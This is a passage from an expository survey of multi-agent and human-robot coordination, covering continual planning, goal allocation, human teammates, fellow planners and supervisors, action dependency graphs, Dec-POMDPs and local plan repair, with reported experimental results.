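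When an agent replans, it drops only the steps that depend on something it can no longer achieve. In the factory example, if the package fails to arrive, the agent drops the three steps that need it but still collects the finished goods and services the machine. Brenner and Nebel keep the remaining steps because partners may be relying on them. Changing one could force a partner to change its plan, which could affect a third agent, and so on.

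### Remembering and forgetting

Brenner and Nebel tested continual planning on 50 random grid problems with 2 to 10 agents, each of which had to reach its own destination. The agents saw only nearby cells and planned separately. Each call to the planner could take at most ten seconds, and a run succeeded if every agent arrived within ten minutes.

One experiment on a grid of 10 × 10 cells varied how far the agents could see and how long they remembered what they had seen. The table shows the percentage of successful runs:

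| Range of sight | No memory | Memory of 5 cycles | Permanent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 37 | 62 | 54 |
| 2 cells | 84 | 88 | 83 |
| 5 cells | 96 | 99 | 90 |
| Whole grid | 100 | – | – |

Agents with limited sight did best when they remembered what they had seen for a while and then forgot it. An agent with permanent memory may keep avoiding a cell long after the agent that blocked it has left. If it forgets the blockage instead, it can use an assertion to plan a route through the cell and then check whether the cell is clear.

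The last row is 100% because Brenner and Nebel kept only problems on which agents that saw the whole grid succeeded, leaving out those on which such agents got stuck or moved in circles. The table therefore shows how much limited sight reduces success on problems that agents can solve when they see the whole grid, not how often agents that plan separately will coordinate successfully.

Seeing more didn't always make planning easier. Agents with full sight replanned almost as often as agents that saw less, because they noticed at once when another agent moved into their path. They often spent more than twice as long planning, because they had to work out whole routes that the other agents could leave to assertions. Brenner and Nebel point out that this isn't a fair comparison of algorithms, because assertions give the planner extra information.

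### Dividing the goals and planning alone

*A Decentralised Online Multi-Agent Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cardoso, 2018) describes Decentralised Online Multi-Agent Planning (DOMAP), which keeps the amount of joint planning small. Agents first bid for goals, with a preference for spreading the work evenly. Each agent then plans for its own goals, and social laws resolve any conflicts during execution.

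Cardoso compared DOMAP with four planners from a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners, SIW, CMAP-t, ADP-legacy and PMR. SIW had been the fastest planner in the competition. The comparison used three domains:

- In Rovers, robots on Mars collect soil and rock samples, take pictures and send back the data.
- In Floods, drones, ground vehicles and boats photograph flooded areas, deliver first-aid kits and sample the water.
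- In Petrobras, ships carry cargo from two Brazilian ports to oil platforms.

Each domain had ten problems of increasing size, and every planner ran 20 times on each. The table gives the average planning time followed by the average execution time, in seconds, on the largest problem:

| Planner | Rovers (22 agents) | Floods (36 agents) | Petrobras (13 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMAP | 3.6 + 27.6 | 6.1 + 11.5 | 1.6 + 4.2 |
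| CMAP-t | 7.7 + 40.3 | 9.3 + 19.3 | 0.6 + 20.2 |
| ADP-legacy | 16.3 + 31.3 | 52.0 + 32.7 | 1.6 + 21.3 |
| PMR | 26.9 + 62.0 | 19.3 + 22.8 | 0.8 + 20.2 |
| SIW | 190.3 + 67.0 | 3,135.9 + 20.8 | 5.1 + 5.7 |

DOMAP had the shortest total time on all three problems, though two planners found a plan faster in Petrobras. On the smallest Rovers problem, DOMAP took 2.3 seconds to plan, while the other planners took between 0.3 and 0.6. Cardoso attributes this mainly to starting the agents and collecting their bids.

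DOMAP's plans were quick to carry out even though they were long. On the largest Rovers problem, they had 349 actions on average, compared with 189 to 224 for the other planners. Because DOMAP spreads the goals over more robots, more of the actions can happen at the same time. This helps if time matters most, but a team that has to save fuel might prefer another planner's plan.

The experiments provide little evidence of how well DOMAP copes with disruption. Cardoso compared the planners offline and did not deliberately make actions fail during execution. Conflicts between agents occurred only in Floods, when several boats tried to use the same narrow waterway. There DOMAP's social law let one boat through and made the others wait, and Cardoso applied the same law to the other planners' solutions. DOMAP's lead therefore comes from how it allocates goals and plans, not from its run-time coordination.

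All three domains are also loosely coupled. If a rover breaks down, the other rovers' plans remain valid, and the team only has to reassign the broken rover's goals. In the factory example, by contrast, a breakdown at the first agency leaves two other agents with steps they can't carry out. These domains show that separate planning can handle large teams when agents rarely need each other, but not how a team would recover from a chain of failures like the one in the factory.

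### When flexibility is not enough

Brenner and Nebel acknowledge that an agent that postpones a decision may find no good option left. In the apartment example, an assertion about moving through a door only requires the robot to learn whether the door is open, so the robot may cross the apartment and find the door closed. It can then turn back.

Lazy repair can leave agents unable to reach their goal. Suppose the second agency's truck has to take a ferry to the factory, and the ferry runs only once a day. Under lazy repair, the truck boards without the package because boarding is still possible. By the time the agents plan the delivery, the package can no longer arrive that day. Back-on-track repair, by contrast, always finds a plan if full replanning would find one from the same situation. Komenda and colleagues advise caution with lazy repair where actions can have harmful effects that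 the agents can't undo.

Frequent replanning also makes agents harder to predict. If the first agency switches to another depot, the second has to change its route, and the factory may have to change its schedule. By the time the factory has done so, the first agency may have found an even better depot. Each change is sensible in itself, but the agents keep invalidating the plans their partners have just made. They could avoid this by changing depots only when the current one becomes unusable, but they would then miss some improvements.

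Finally, some failures are irreparable, meaning that no plan leads from the resulting situation to the goal. If the only truck that can carry the package breaks down, replanning won't produce another one. The agencies have to keep a spare truck available before they need it, even though it may stand unused for months. Similarly, a robot can change its plan and recharge while it has enough power to reach a charger, but it can't move once its battery is flat. It therefore has to plan its work so that it always keeps enough charge to return to the charger.

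## Working with people who have not agreed to a plan

In the examples so far, robots and companies abandon a plan only when something goes wrong. A person may depart from a plan simply because they never agreed to it or don't know it exists. Bolander and colleagues expect implicit coordination to suit teams that include such people. The usual argument for this assumes that people don't state a full plan, don't follow one exactly, and change their minds.

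These assumptions are about teammates, who work alongside a robot. People can also be fellow planners, who make part of the plan, or supervisors, who check and correct what a machine plans or does. Fellow planners and supervisors have more to gain than teammates from coordinating before execution.

### Leaving the person free to choose

Most systems that divide work between a person and a robot assign tasks to both. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns tasks only to the robot. The person does whatever they like, and can tell the robot what to do or what to leave alone. A camera follows the person's hands and the objects they touch, and a language model turns spoken requests into numbers.

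The robot gives each activity a score by multiplying several factors, and takes the activity with the lowest score above zero. A factor of 0 rules out an activity, for example one that somebody has already done. A request from the person multiplies the score by 0.01 if they want the robot to do the activity, and by 100 if they want to do it themselves. Another factor is higher for objects near the person's hand, so the robot tends to take objects that are further away.

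Suppose a screwdriver and a wrench have to go into an open drawer, and the screwdriver is twice as far from the person's hand as the wrench:

| What the person does | Cost of the screwdriver | Cost of the wrench | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Puts the screwdriver away |
| Says "leave the screwdriver to me" | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Puts the wrench away |
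| Picks up the screwdriver | 0 | 0 | Waits, because both tools go into the same drawer |

The robot therefore needs only a partial request, or none. If the person does an activity incorrectly, the robot gives that activity a factor of 0.001, which normally makes the robot correct it next.

The main experiment had fourteen participants. No two execution patterns were alike, people's requests covered only part of the task, and most participants preferred this arrangement to assigned roles. These results support the first assumption, at least for light assembly work that people can do in many orders. The participants might still have been able to state a full plan if the robot had needed one. The method also assumes that no activity makes another impossible, so it can't stop the robot from closing the drawer too early.

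### Following a plan and departing from it

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) tests what happens when a robot does or doesn't adjust to a person's choices. In an online experiment, each participant controlled an avatar and had to complete a set of tasks with a virtual robot as quickly as possible. Some tasks needed only one of them, and others needed both at once. The experiment compared three robots:

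| Robot | When it learns which task the person has chosen | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | Divides up the tasks at the start and does its own share whatever the person does |
| Reactive | When the person gets there | Divides up the remaining tasks again |
| Predictive | Before the person gets there | Divides up the remaining tasks again, but sooner |

Goal inference improved both the team's performance and how participants perceived it. A robot can infer this early information from the person's movements, as in Bayesian delegation. But the fixed robot had made its plan alone, so the experiment doesn't compare adjusting with following a plan that the person had agreed to.

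A robot can also allow for unpredictable partners when it plans. In *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), participants played eight rounds with each of three robot policies. One policy didn't adapt to what people spontaneously did, and participants struggled to find behaviour that made the robot respond appropriately. With the two more robust policies, every participant succeeded in more than four rounds.

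People will often follow a robot's plan if they know what it is. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and a robot had to turn a table together. After the two tried to turn it in opposite directions, users were generally more likely to switch to the robot's direction if the robot told them which way to turn than if it only turned the table that way itself. Some people who seem unwilling to follow a plan may therefore just not know what it is.

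People may know a plan without having agreed to their part in it. In the study for *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), researchers read participants the four main steps for assembling a toy car and told them the robot had the same understanding of the plan. Participants could still refuse a request, ignore the robot or propose a different division of the work, for instance by asking it to bring the drill so they could put on the wheels.

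There is less evidence on how often people change their minds. The users who gave way at the table did so because of the robot. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that adapts when a person's intentions change during a task. In a survey before the experiment, the ten participants generally trusted robots with simple tasks but were less willing to work with them, apparently because they doubted that robots could interpret their intentions. This gives designers a reason to make robots track intentions, but it doesn't show how often intentions change.

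People can prefer working with a robot even when it slows them down. Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked 18 people to build a seven-layer coloured tower from memory, using blocks that were partly out of reach. The participants worked alone, with a robot that helped only on request, and with one that brought blocks and pointed out errors unprompted. They took longer with either robot than alone, yet 67% preferred the robot that acted unprompted and 78% found it the most useful.

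### A robot that watches, waits and replans

In 2021, Bolander and colleagues connected their planner to two cameras and a humanoid robot called Pepper. The robot first computes an implicitly coordinated policy, one in which each agent will know how to continue when its turn comes. It then repeats these steps:

1. It looks for actions by itself or the person. The software recognises faces, body poses and markers on objects, and detects actions from changes in what it sees.
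2. It updates its model of the facts and of who knows what. It works out the possible outcomes of each action and drops those that don't match what it has observed.
3. If the agents have reached the goal, it stops.
4. If the policy gives the robot an action in the new situation, it carries out that action.
5. If the policy gives the robot nothing to do but gives somebody an action in every world that might be the actual one, the robot waits.
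6. Otherwise, it replans from the current situation. If it can't find a policy, it gives up.

In the missing-glasses example, if only the robot can look in the two boxes, the loop might run like this:

| What has happened | What the robot's model contains | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The woman has asked for help | The glasses are in box 1 or box 2, and neither agent knows which | Looks in box 1 |
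| The robot has found box 1 empty | The robot knows that they are in box 2; the woman knows that the robot knows where they are, but doesn't know herself | Says that they are in box 2 |
| The robot has told her | It is common knowledge that she knows where they are | Stops |

Now suppose the woman carries box 1 into another room before the robot has looked. The policy has no action for this situation, so the robot replans. Its new policy can start with box 2, which is just as informative.

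If the woman can also look in the boxes, the shortest policy has the robot wait until she has looked, then stop. But the loop sets no limit on waiting, and she may expect the robot to look. If she doesn't look, the robot will keep waiting, and they will be deadlocked like two lazy agents at a door.

Bolander and colleagues demonstrated the robot on two kinds of task. In one, the robot and a person each look for their own cube in four closed boxes, of which each can reach only two. The planner has the robot look in its two boxes and speak only if it finds the person's cube. In the other, the two cross a grid taped on the floor, and neither knows exactly where the other is going. The demonstrations show that the method works with real cameras and a real person, but didn't measure how well people unfamiliar with the robot could work with it.

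The person and the robot also had to act one at a time, so that the robot would register their actions in the right order. The robot signalled turns with its lights, and green meant the person could move. The person didn't need to know the robot's plan, but did need to know this rule beforehand.

The model can't represent false beliefs. Suppose the woman sees her glasses in box 1 and leaves the room, and the robot then moves them to box 2. She is still certain they are in box 1, but in the model she can only know where they are or be unsure. If the robot treats her as unsure, it can't foresee that she will go straight to box 1. The planner also can't find policies that contain loops, such as repeating a question until the person answers.

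### Anticipating what a person will wrongly believe

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) addresses the case of a person who leaves while the robot keeps working. In its example, two boxes and some cubes are on a main table, and a white cube is on another table. The person and the robot must put each table's cubes in a separate box, but they can choose which box to use for which table. Only the person can walk to the other table.

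Suppose the main table has just one cube, a red one, and the boxes are opaque:

| What the person does | What the robot does | Where the person thinks the red cube might be |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the other table | Picks up the red cube | On the table or in the robot's hand |
| Picks up the white cube | Puts the red cube in box 1 | On the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2 |
| Returns and looks around | Nothing | In box 1 or in box 2 |

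The person needs an empty box for the white cube but can't tell which one is empty. In the plan, the person may ask or do nothing, and if they do nothing, the robot says that box 2 is empty. If the boxes were transparent, the person would see which box held the red cube, and neither the person nor the robot would have to speak.

To plan ahead, the planner tracks what the robot believes, what the person probably believes, and what the person expects the robot to do. Its plan branches on the person's choices because the robot can't control them. The robot corrects a false belief if the person is about to act on it, but leaves it alone if it makes no difference to the task. If the person's next action depends on a fact they are unsure about, they can ask or the robot can tell them.

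An earlier version of the planner had the robot speak as soon as the person returned. It assumed that the person would have out-of-date beliefs and might put the white cube in box 1. The 2024 version assumes that people realise the robot may have been busy while they were away.

The robot can sometimes avoid speaking by delaying an action. If there is also a yellow cube on the main table, the robot can hold on to it until the person returns and then put it in box 1 while they watch. The person can infer that the red cube is also in box 1, because both cubes came from the same table.

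Shekhar and colleagues tested how long planning took:

| Cubes | Boxes | Most actions the robot can take while the person is away | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Transparent | 2 | 9 seconds |
| 2 | Opaque | 2 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | Transparent | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Opaque | 2 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | Transparent | 4 | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| 3 | Opaque | 4 | 3 hours 29 minutes |

They also tried a cooking task, in which the person fetches spices from the pantry while the robot prepares vegetables. On returning, the person can't tell by looking whether the robot has washed or seasoned the vegetables. Planning took between 38 seconds and 9 minutes.

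The robot does this planning before the work starts, so the person doesn't have to wait for it. But it couldn't replan this way during a job if the person did something the model didn't cover. Shekhar and colleagues consider the method suitable for short, face-to-face interactions. An older framework had adapted to unpredictable human behaviour in their user tests, but they were still evaluating the new planner when they published it.

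*Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) describes a real-time planner that accounts for what the person can see. The robot adapts its route to keep the person informed, which reduced participants' unnecessary movements without worsening the team's overall performance.

The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) intervenes later. In one example, a man, David, is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent as long as his mistake doesn't hold him up, and fetches the apple from the refrigerator only when he fails to find it. David doesn't have to listen to information he may never need, but he may make a fruitless search that Shekhar and colleagues' robot would try to prevent.

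### People as fellow planners

People who plan together have to coordinate while planning, since their parts must fit together before anyone can carry them out. *Coordinating Planning Activity and Information Flow in a Distributed Planning System* (desJardins and Wolverton, 1998) describes Distributed SIPE, which supports people who each work on part of one plan.

If one person chooses a landing site and another arranges the helicopters, moving the site could change how many helicopters the second person needs. Distributed SIPE gives each planner a view of the overall plan that shows how other people's parts affect their own decisions. It also identifies information that might matter to someone else, shares it automatically, and merges the parts into a complete plan. Its developers demonstrated it to planners from the US Navy and Marine Corps, but the demonstration doesn't establish whether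 it improved their plans.

The system has to be selective about what it shares. *Controlling Communication in Distributed Planning Using Irrelevance Reasoning* (Wolverton and desJardins, 1998) points out that planners may produce incorrect plans if they receive too little information, while too much can overload the network and the computers.

Too much information can overload people as well. *Active Coordination of Distributed Human Planners* (Myers, Jarvis and Lee, 2002) describes CODA, a system for planning military special operations. Planners had been passing on changes by word of mouth or at scheduled meetings, so important news could arrive late or not at all. With CODA, each person specifies which changes they want to hear about, such as a delay of more than an hour in securing a church, or the loss of more than two helicopters. The system monitors everyone's edits and notifies only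 the people who asked. This works well if planners can tell in advance which changes will affect them.

Myers and colleagues argue for keeping people in charge of such plans because good strategy depends on intuition and experience that are hard to program, and because human planners are reluctant to hand over full control even where automation is possible.

People can contribute to a plan in advance even if they can't know the details. In disaster response, most goals emerge only during execution. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance* describes a system in which people set a strategy that limits which agents may take on which goals, and the system assigns the goals as events unfold. The system outperformed a highly trained team that coordinated by radio with a traditional command centre.

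### People as supervisors

A supervisor can inspect and correct a plan before it takes effect. In *SHRIMP* (2026), Schroder, Cheng and colleagues describe an interface for doing this with a pair of robot arms. The user types a request, such as clearing everything on a table into a box, and a language model writes a plan. The user can watch the plan in a physics simulation, change individual steps or rephrase the request, and then run the plan on the real arms. The simulation might show, for example, that a bowl released at the edge of a bin will fall off the side.

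In an experiment with 35 people, participants felt more in control and found the robot more transparent with this interface than with a version that hid the plan. These are impressions, however, and people can feel in control of a plan without noticing its flaws.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, measured whether supervision led to correct results. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete with a language-model agent in a simulated environment. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, check and correct each action during execution, do both, or do neither. The table gives the percentage of correct results for three of the tasks and the average for all six:

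| Task | Neither | Correct actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency transactions | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Set and change an alarm | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The agent's plan for the currency task put both transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it missed a transaction, and only people who could edit the plan were able to prevent this. The trip plan was correct, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out, so it helped to correct the agent's actions but not to edit the plan. The alarm plan was also correct, and some participants made it worse by editing it.

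Across the six tasks, the differences in average success were not statistically significant. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now old. Newer models should write better plans, so supervisors will have fewer flawed plans to fix and will more often risk making a good plan worse.

Many participants also failed to recognise bad plans. Three of the six plans were flawed, and among participants who could view but not edit them, only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed plan. Letting people edit plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and involving them in both planning and execution increased their mental workload. A supervisor's approval is therefore weak evidence that a plan is sound, unless the supervisor can test it, for example in a simulation.

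Supervisors can also wait and correct a robot while it works. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people watched a robot arm put shapes into holes of the same colour and interrupted it whenever they saw fit. This kind of supervision is reasonable when people can undo a mistake, such as by taking a shape out of the wrong hole. A bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, so the supervisor has to check it before the agent makes it, either by reviewing the whole plan or by approving that one action.

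### Knowing what to expect and changing roles

Planning ahead also helps teammates, because it can let them know what the robot is going to do, even if they don't see the plan. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes robots that choose plans whose remaining steps are easy to predict once a person has seen the first few. In an experiment, participants steered a small robot and had to adapt to a second robot as it visited five power sources to switch them off. The second robot followed either the optimal plan or one that should be predictable after its first action. Like legible moves, predictable plans may be somewhat less efficient.

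A person's role may also change during a job. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table might check its plan in a simulation and approve it. While the robot is clearing the cups, the person notices that guests are about to arrive and starts carrying plates to the kitchen. The person is now a teammate as well as a supervisor, but the approved plan still has the robot picking up those plates. A robot that tracks what the person has done, as Merlo and colleagues' does, can skip those plates and move on to the glasses.

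## Combining advance agreement with adjustment during execution

Many coordination systems combine advance agreement with adjustment during execution. For example, a robot may clear a table from an approved plan but skip the plates somebody has already carried away. The systems differ in what the agents settle before they start, which may be the order in which they use a shared place, a rule for responding to every observation, an outline of the work, or only who does which task.

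### Fixed order, open timing

Path-finding plans usually assume that robots move in step. Real robots slow down when they carry a heavy shelf or wait for a person to get out of the way, and a plan that was safe with perfect timing can cause a collision. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, keep the order in which robots pass through each cell and drop the timetable. They record the order in an action dependency graph, which has a node for every action and an arrow from each action to any action that has to wait for it.

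Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule*, use an example with two vehicles:

```
A --- B --- C --- D
            |
E --- F --- G --- H
```

Robot 1 has to get from A to H and robot 2 from E to D, so they cross the link between C and G in opposite directions. The agreed plan sends robot 1 first. If every move takes one minute (a simplification of the original example), the graph and the expected times are:

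| Move | Has to wait for | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: A to B | – | 0–1 |
| Robot 1: B to C | Its own previous move | 1–2 |
| Robot 1: C to G | Its own previous move | 2–3 |
| Robot 1: G to H | Its own previous move | 3–4 |
| Robot 2: E to F | – | 0–1 |
| Robot 2: F to G | Its own previous move, and robot 1's move from G to H | 4–5 |
| Robot 2: G to C | Its own previous move, and robot 1's move from C to G | 5–6 |
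| Robot 2: C to D | Its own previous move | 6–7 |

A robot may start a move once everything in the middle column has happened. If robot 1 runs ten seconds late, robot 2 leaves F ten seconds late, and neither needs a new plan. Berndt and colleagues prove that robots that follow the graph never collide and always finish, provided the graph has no cycle and every delay eventually ends.

Some otherwise valid plans contain a cycle. For example, four robots in a two-by-two block of cells can all move one cell clockwise at the same instant, but in the graph each robot waits for the next one to leave. Hönig and colleagues therefore have the planner rule out such plans. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) also excludes plans in which one robot enters a cell in the same step as another leaves it.

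Once the order is fixed, robots can handle ordinary delays without any search and only have to report each move they finish. The team still has to find a collision-free joint plan first, and a late robot delays every robot scheduled behind it.

Hönig and colleagues tested the graph in a simulated warehouse with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 stations where people pick items from the shelves. The stations were in use 24% of the time over 500 seconds, compared with 9% when all the robots had to finish one step before any could start the next.

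The robots also kept working during replanning, which took 15 seconds on average. The system first chooses a set of upcoming moves for the robots to make under the old plan, and adds every unfinished move those depend on. It then computes the new plan from the positions the robots will be in after these moves.

### When to change the order

If somebody blocks robot 1 at B for ten minutes, keeping the agreed order becomes expensive:

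| Situation | Robot 1 arrives | Robot 2 arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Delay, robot 1 still goes first | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Delay, robot 2 goes first | 14 | 4 | 18 |

To let robot 2 go first, the system has to reverse the order at both C and G. If it reversed only the order at G, robot 1 would wait in C for robot 2 to leave G, while robot 2 waited in G for robot 1 to leave C. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) discusses such groups of arrows, which a system must reverse together or not at all.

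Berndt and colleagues repeatedly choose the order that minimises the vehicles' total completion time, given the delays so far, and reject any choice that creates a cycle. In simulations with random delays, their vehicles finished sooner than vehicles that kept the original order. However, the system has to solve an optimisation problem repeatedly during execution.

Reversing arrows cannot give a robot a different route. That takes replanning, which often saves no time. Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, ran 12,000 simulated experiments in which an obstacle temporarily blocked a cell and the robots replanned once, at a random time. On average, the obstacle added 5.6% to the robots' total travel time, and replanning hardly changed that. Replanning saved time in only about 7% of the experiments, though it sometimes saved almost 200 seconds.

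They then trained a small neural network to predict the saving, mainly from how late the robots' recent actions had been. Replanning only when the network predicted a saving of at least one second recovered 94.6% of the time that replanning at those moments could have saved. But the benefit of replanning itself was modest. Where it helped at all, even perfect predictions would have recovered an average of only 29% of the time lost to the obstacle.

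### Fixed policies, open course

A dependency graph is enough when the robots know where they have to go. If what they should do depends on what each of them finds out along the way, they can instead agree on a policy for each agent. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, and a set of states with a probability for each of being the initial state;
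- a set of actions for each agent, where a joint action **a** contains one action per agent;
- the probability T(s′ | s, **a**) that joint action **a** leads from state s to state s′;
- a reward R(s, **a**), which the whole team shares;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability O(**o** | **a**, s′) that the agents together observe **o**;
- a horizon h, the number of steps.

Agent i's policy gives an action for every sequence of observations that agent i might have made. It cannot depend on what the others have observed. The planner looks for the combination of policies that maximises the expected total reward:

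```
E[ R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + ... + R(s_(h-1), a_(h-1)) ]
```

A strong policy has to reach the goal in every case. Here, a policy that sometimes fails can be the best one available.

Two robots in front of two doors show why it helps to compute the policies together. The exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each robot gets one sensor reading, which is correct 85% of the time, and the robots can't communicate. They earn 10 points if both push the correct door and lose 10 if both push the wrong one. How they should use their readings depends on what they lose by pushing different doors:

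| Policies | Both correct | Both wrong | Different doors | Expected points if a mismatch costs 10 | Expected points if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot follows its own reading | 72.25% | 2.25% | 25.5% | 4.45 | −3.2 |
| Both push left regardless | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for a mismatch is 40 points, the robots score highest by ignoring their sensors. A robot that reasoned only from its own reading would never reach that conclusion.

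This example has just 16 combinations of policies, because each robot has four ways to turn one reading into a push. If the robots can instead choose at every step between pushing either door and taking another reading, the numbers grow much faster:

| Steps | Policies per robot | Combinations for two robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | About 4.8 million |
| 4 | About 14 million | About 2 × 10¹⁴ |

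Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, even for two agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether some combination of policies achieves a given expected reward within a horizon no longer than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose positive answers an algorithm can check in exponential time, given the right evidence. It includes EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this question. The same question for a single agent is PSPACE-complete, and it is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps.

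Once the agents have their policies, they need no messages or further planning, because each looks up its next action. All the difficulty is in computing the policies beforehand, which is harder than planning in any other approach in this section. The policies are also only as good as the probabilities used to compute them, and the agents have no instructions for events missing from the model.

### Fixed outline, open details

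Partial global planning requires much less agreement in advance. Durfee and Lesser developed it for networks of sensor stations that track vehicles by sound. Each station plans its own analysis in detail but sends the others only a summary of its objective, main steps and their expected times. A station that receives summaries looks for plans that serve one larger goal, such as following the same vehicle. It combines them into a partial global plan, works out a better order for the main steps and decides which results the stations should exchange. Then it adapts its own detailed plan.

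For example, a vehicle might drive through the area of a western station, then through a strip that both stations can hear, then through the area of an eastern one:

| Stage | Western station | Eastern station |
|---|---|---|
| Plans made alone | Its own area, then the strip | The strip, then its own area |
| After exchanging summaries | The strip, then its own area | Its own area, starting where the western station's result places the vehicle |

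The western station handles the strip because its recordings there are clearer, and does so first because the eastern station can use the result. The eastern station no longer repeats that work. Neither station needs to know how the other will carry out its steps.

When the western station falls behind, it has to decide whether the delay is large enough to announce. If it reports every small delay, both stations spend their time revising plans, but if it reports only large ones, the eastern station may wait for a result that is not coming soon. The designer has to choose a tolerance that balances these problems, because none avoids both.

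The stations do not need to exchange complete plans and can begin before everyone has agreed. However, they must keep exchanging messages throughout the work. Because summaries take time to arrive, two stations may follow different versions of the outline for a while, and then both might analyse the strip, or neither might.

### Firm steps now, negotiable steps later

Sensor stations can usually tolerate such a mismatch, but a Mars rover that transmits while no orbiter is receiving wastes energy and may lose a day's work. In *Shared Activity Coordination*, Clement and Barrett therefore make the agents agree firmly on each joint step shortly before it happens and leave later steps open.

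A shared activity is a record that several agents keep in their otherwise separate plans. For a data transfer, it might specify the start time, the amount of data, and which agent sends and which receives. It also specifies who may change what. In one of Clement and Barrett's examples, the orbiter may reschedule the transfer and the rover may change the amount of data. The rover can add that it is available only during two eight-minute periods, without revealing the rest of its plan.

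How much the agents may still change depends on how soon the activity is due:

| When the activity is due | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| Within the commit window | Nothing, because the planner has already passed the activity on for execution |
| Within the consensus window, which follows it | Settle the matter by a simple rule, such as accepting or rejecting the current proposal |
| Later | Negotiate, make counterproposals, or give the task to another agent |

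The consensus window must be long enough for the necessary messages to get through. In the Mars test, it usually covered two opportunities to communicate. If an orbiter passes over the rover at hours 4, 12, 20 and 28, and a transfer is due at hour 30, the last two opportunities are at hours 20 and 28. Open negotiation must therefore end by hour 20, ten hours before the transfer. Clement and Barrett give an algorithm that works backwards from the deadline to find the shortest safe window for a given voting or decision procedure.

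Their simulation covered three days with two rovers and three orbiters. Each rover had more than 900 tasks and each orbiter more than 1,300. When they planned separately, the rovers scheduled drives to start before the necessary instructions from Earth could arrive. After a minute and a half of coordination, the rovers and the orbiter Odyssey agreed to route the messages through Odyssey, which delivered the instructions in time. The researchers then made one rover cancel its first day and delay everything by a day. It repaired most of its own plan before notifying Odyssey, and the two reached a new agreement in under a minute.

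The test shows that the method can run on plans of realistic size, but Clement and Barrett did not compare it with any alternative. Shared activities spare the agents from settling distant steps that will probably change anyway, but the agents still need a reliable opportunity to communicate before each joint step. The orbiter Mars Express was in view of the rovers only once every 96 hours, so the researchers gave it no consensus window, and the planners had to resolve conflicts during transmission.

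### A central plan with local repairs

*GLocal* (Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues) starts with a complete plan from a central planner. When a robot breaks down, the others try to redistribute its tasks among themselves and call the planner again only if that fails.

The robot that discovers the breakdown offers each unfinished task to every robot within range. Each robot with the right equipment replies with a score of 1/d, where d is the task's distance from the robot or from the nearest task already on its list, whichever is shorter. For example, if a task needs a camera, a robot with one that will pass within 5 metres scores 0.2 and another that will pass within 10 metres scores 0.1, so the first robot gets the task. If no robot within range has the equipment a task needs, such as a drill, the discoverer asks the planner for a new plan. All the robots then clear their task lists and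 wait.

Frasheri and colleagues simulated ten robots on a square 200 metres wide, with a communication range of 100 metres. They tried 50, 100 and 150 tasks and up to seven breakdowns, with 30 runs in each setting:

| | Planner only | Robots only | GLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time with one or two breakdowns | Shortest | Longer | Longer |
| Mission time as breakdowns increase | Gets worse, and is the longest with seven breakdowns and 100 or 150 tasks | Shorter than planner-only with seven breakdowns | Shortest |
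| Messages between robots | Fewest | Generally the most | In between |

GLocal called the planner between 1 and 3.5 times on average, close to the range in which relying on the planner alone worked best. Frasheri and colleagues use this to explain GLocal's success, saying that it benefits from a few good central plans without stopping the whole team after every breakdown.

The exact crossover depends on the planner's speed. The robots stood still while a genetic algorithm ran for 1,000 generations, and with a faster planner, central replanning would remain the best choice for longer. The tasks had no required order, so a robot could take over a task without disrupting another robot's schedule. In the relay of packages through a depot to a factory, a local repair would more often fail and send the problem back to the planner. GLocal also still needs the initial central search, and it adds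 the robots' negotiation messages.

### Asking for help along the way

GLocal's robots know the team's tasks from the start. The agents in *Continual Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Initiative Action and Interaction* (Brenner, 2008) know even less about their future cooperation. An agent plans for a whole group before the others have agreed to anything, and asks for their help when its plan reaches a step that needs them. The method builds on continual planning and uses assertions to postpone what an agent can't yet work out.

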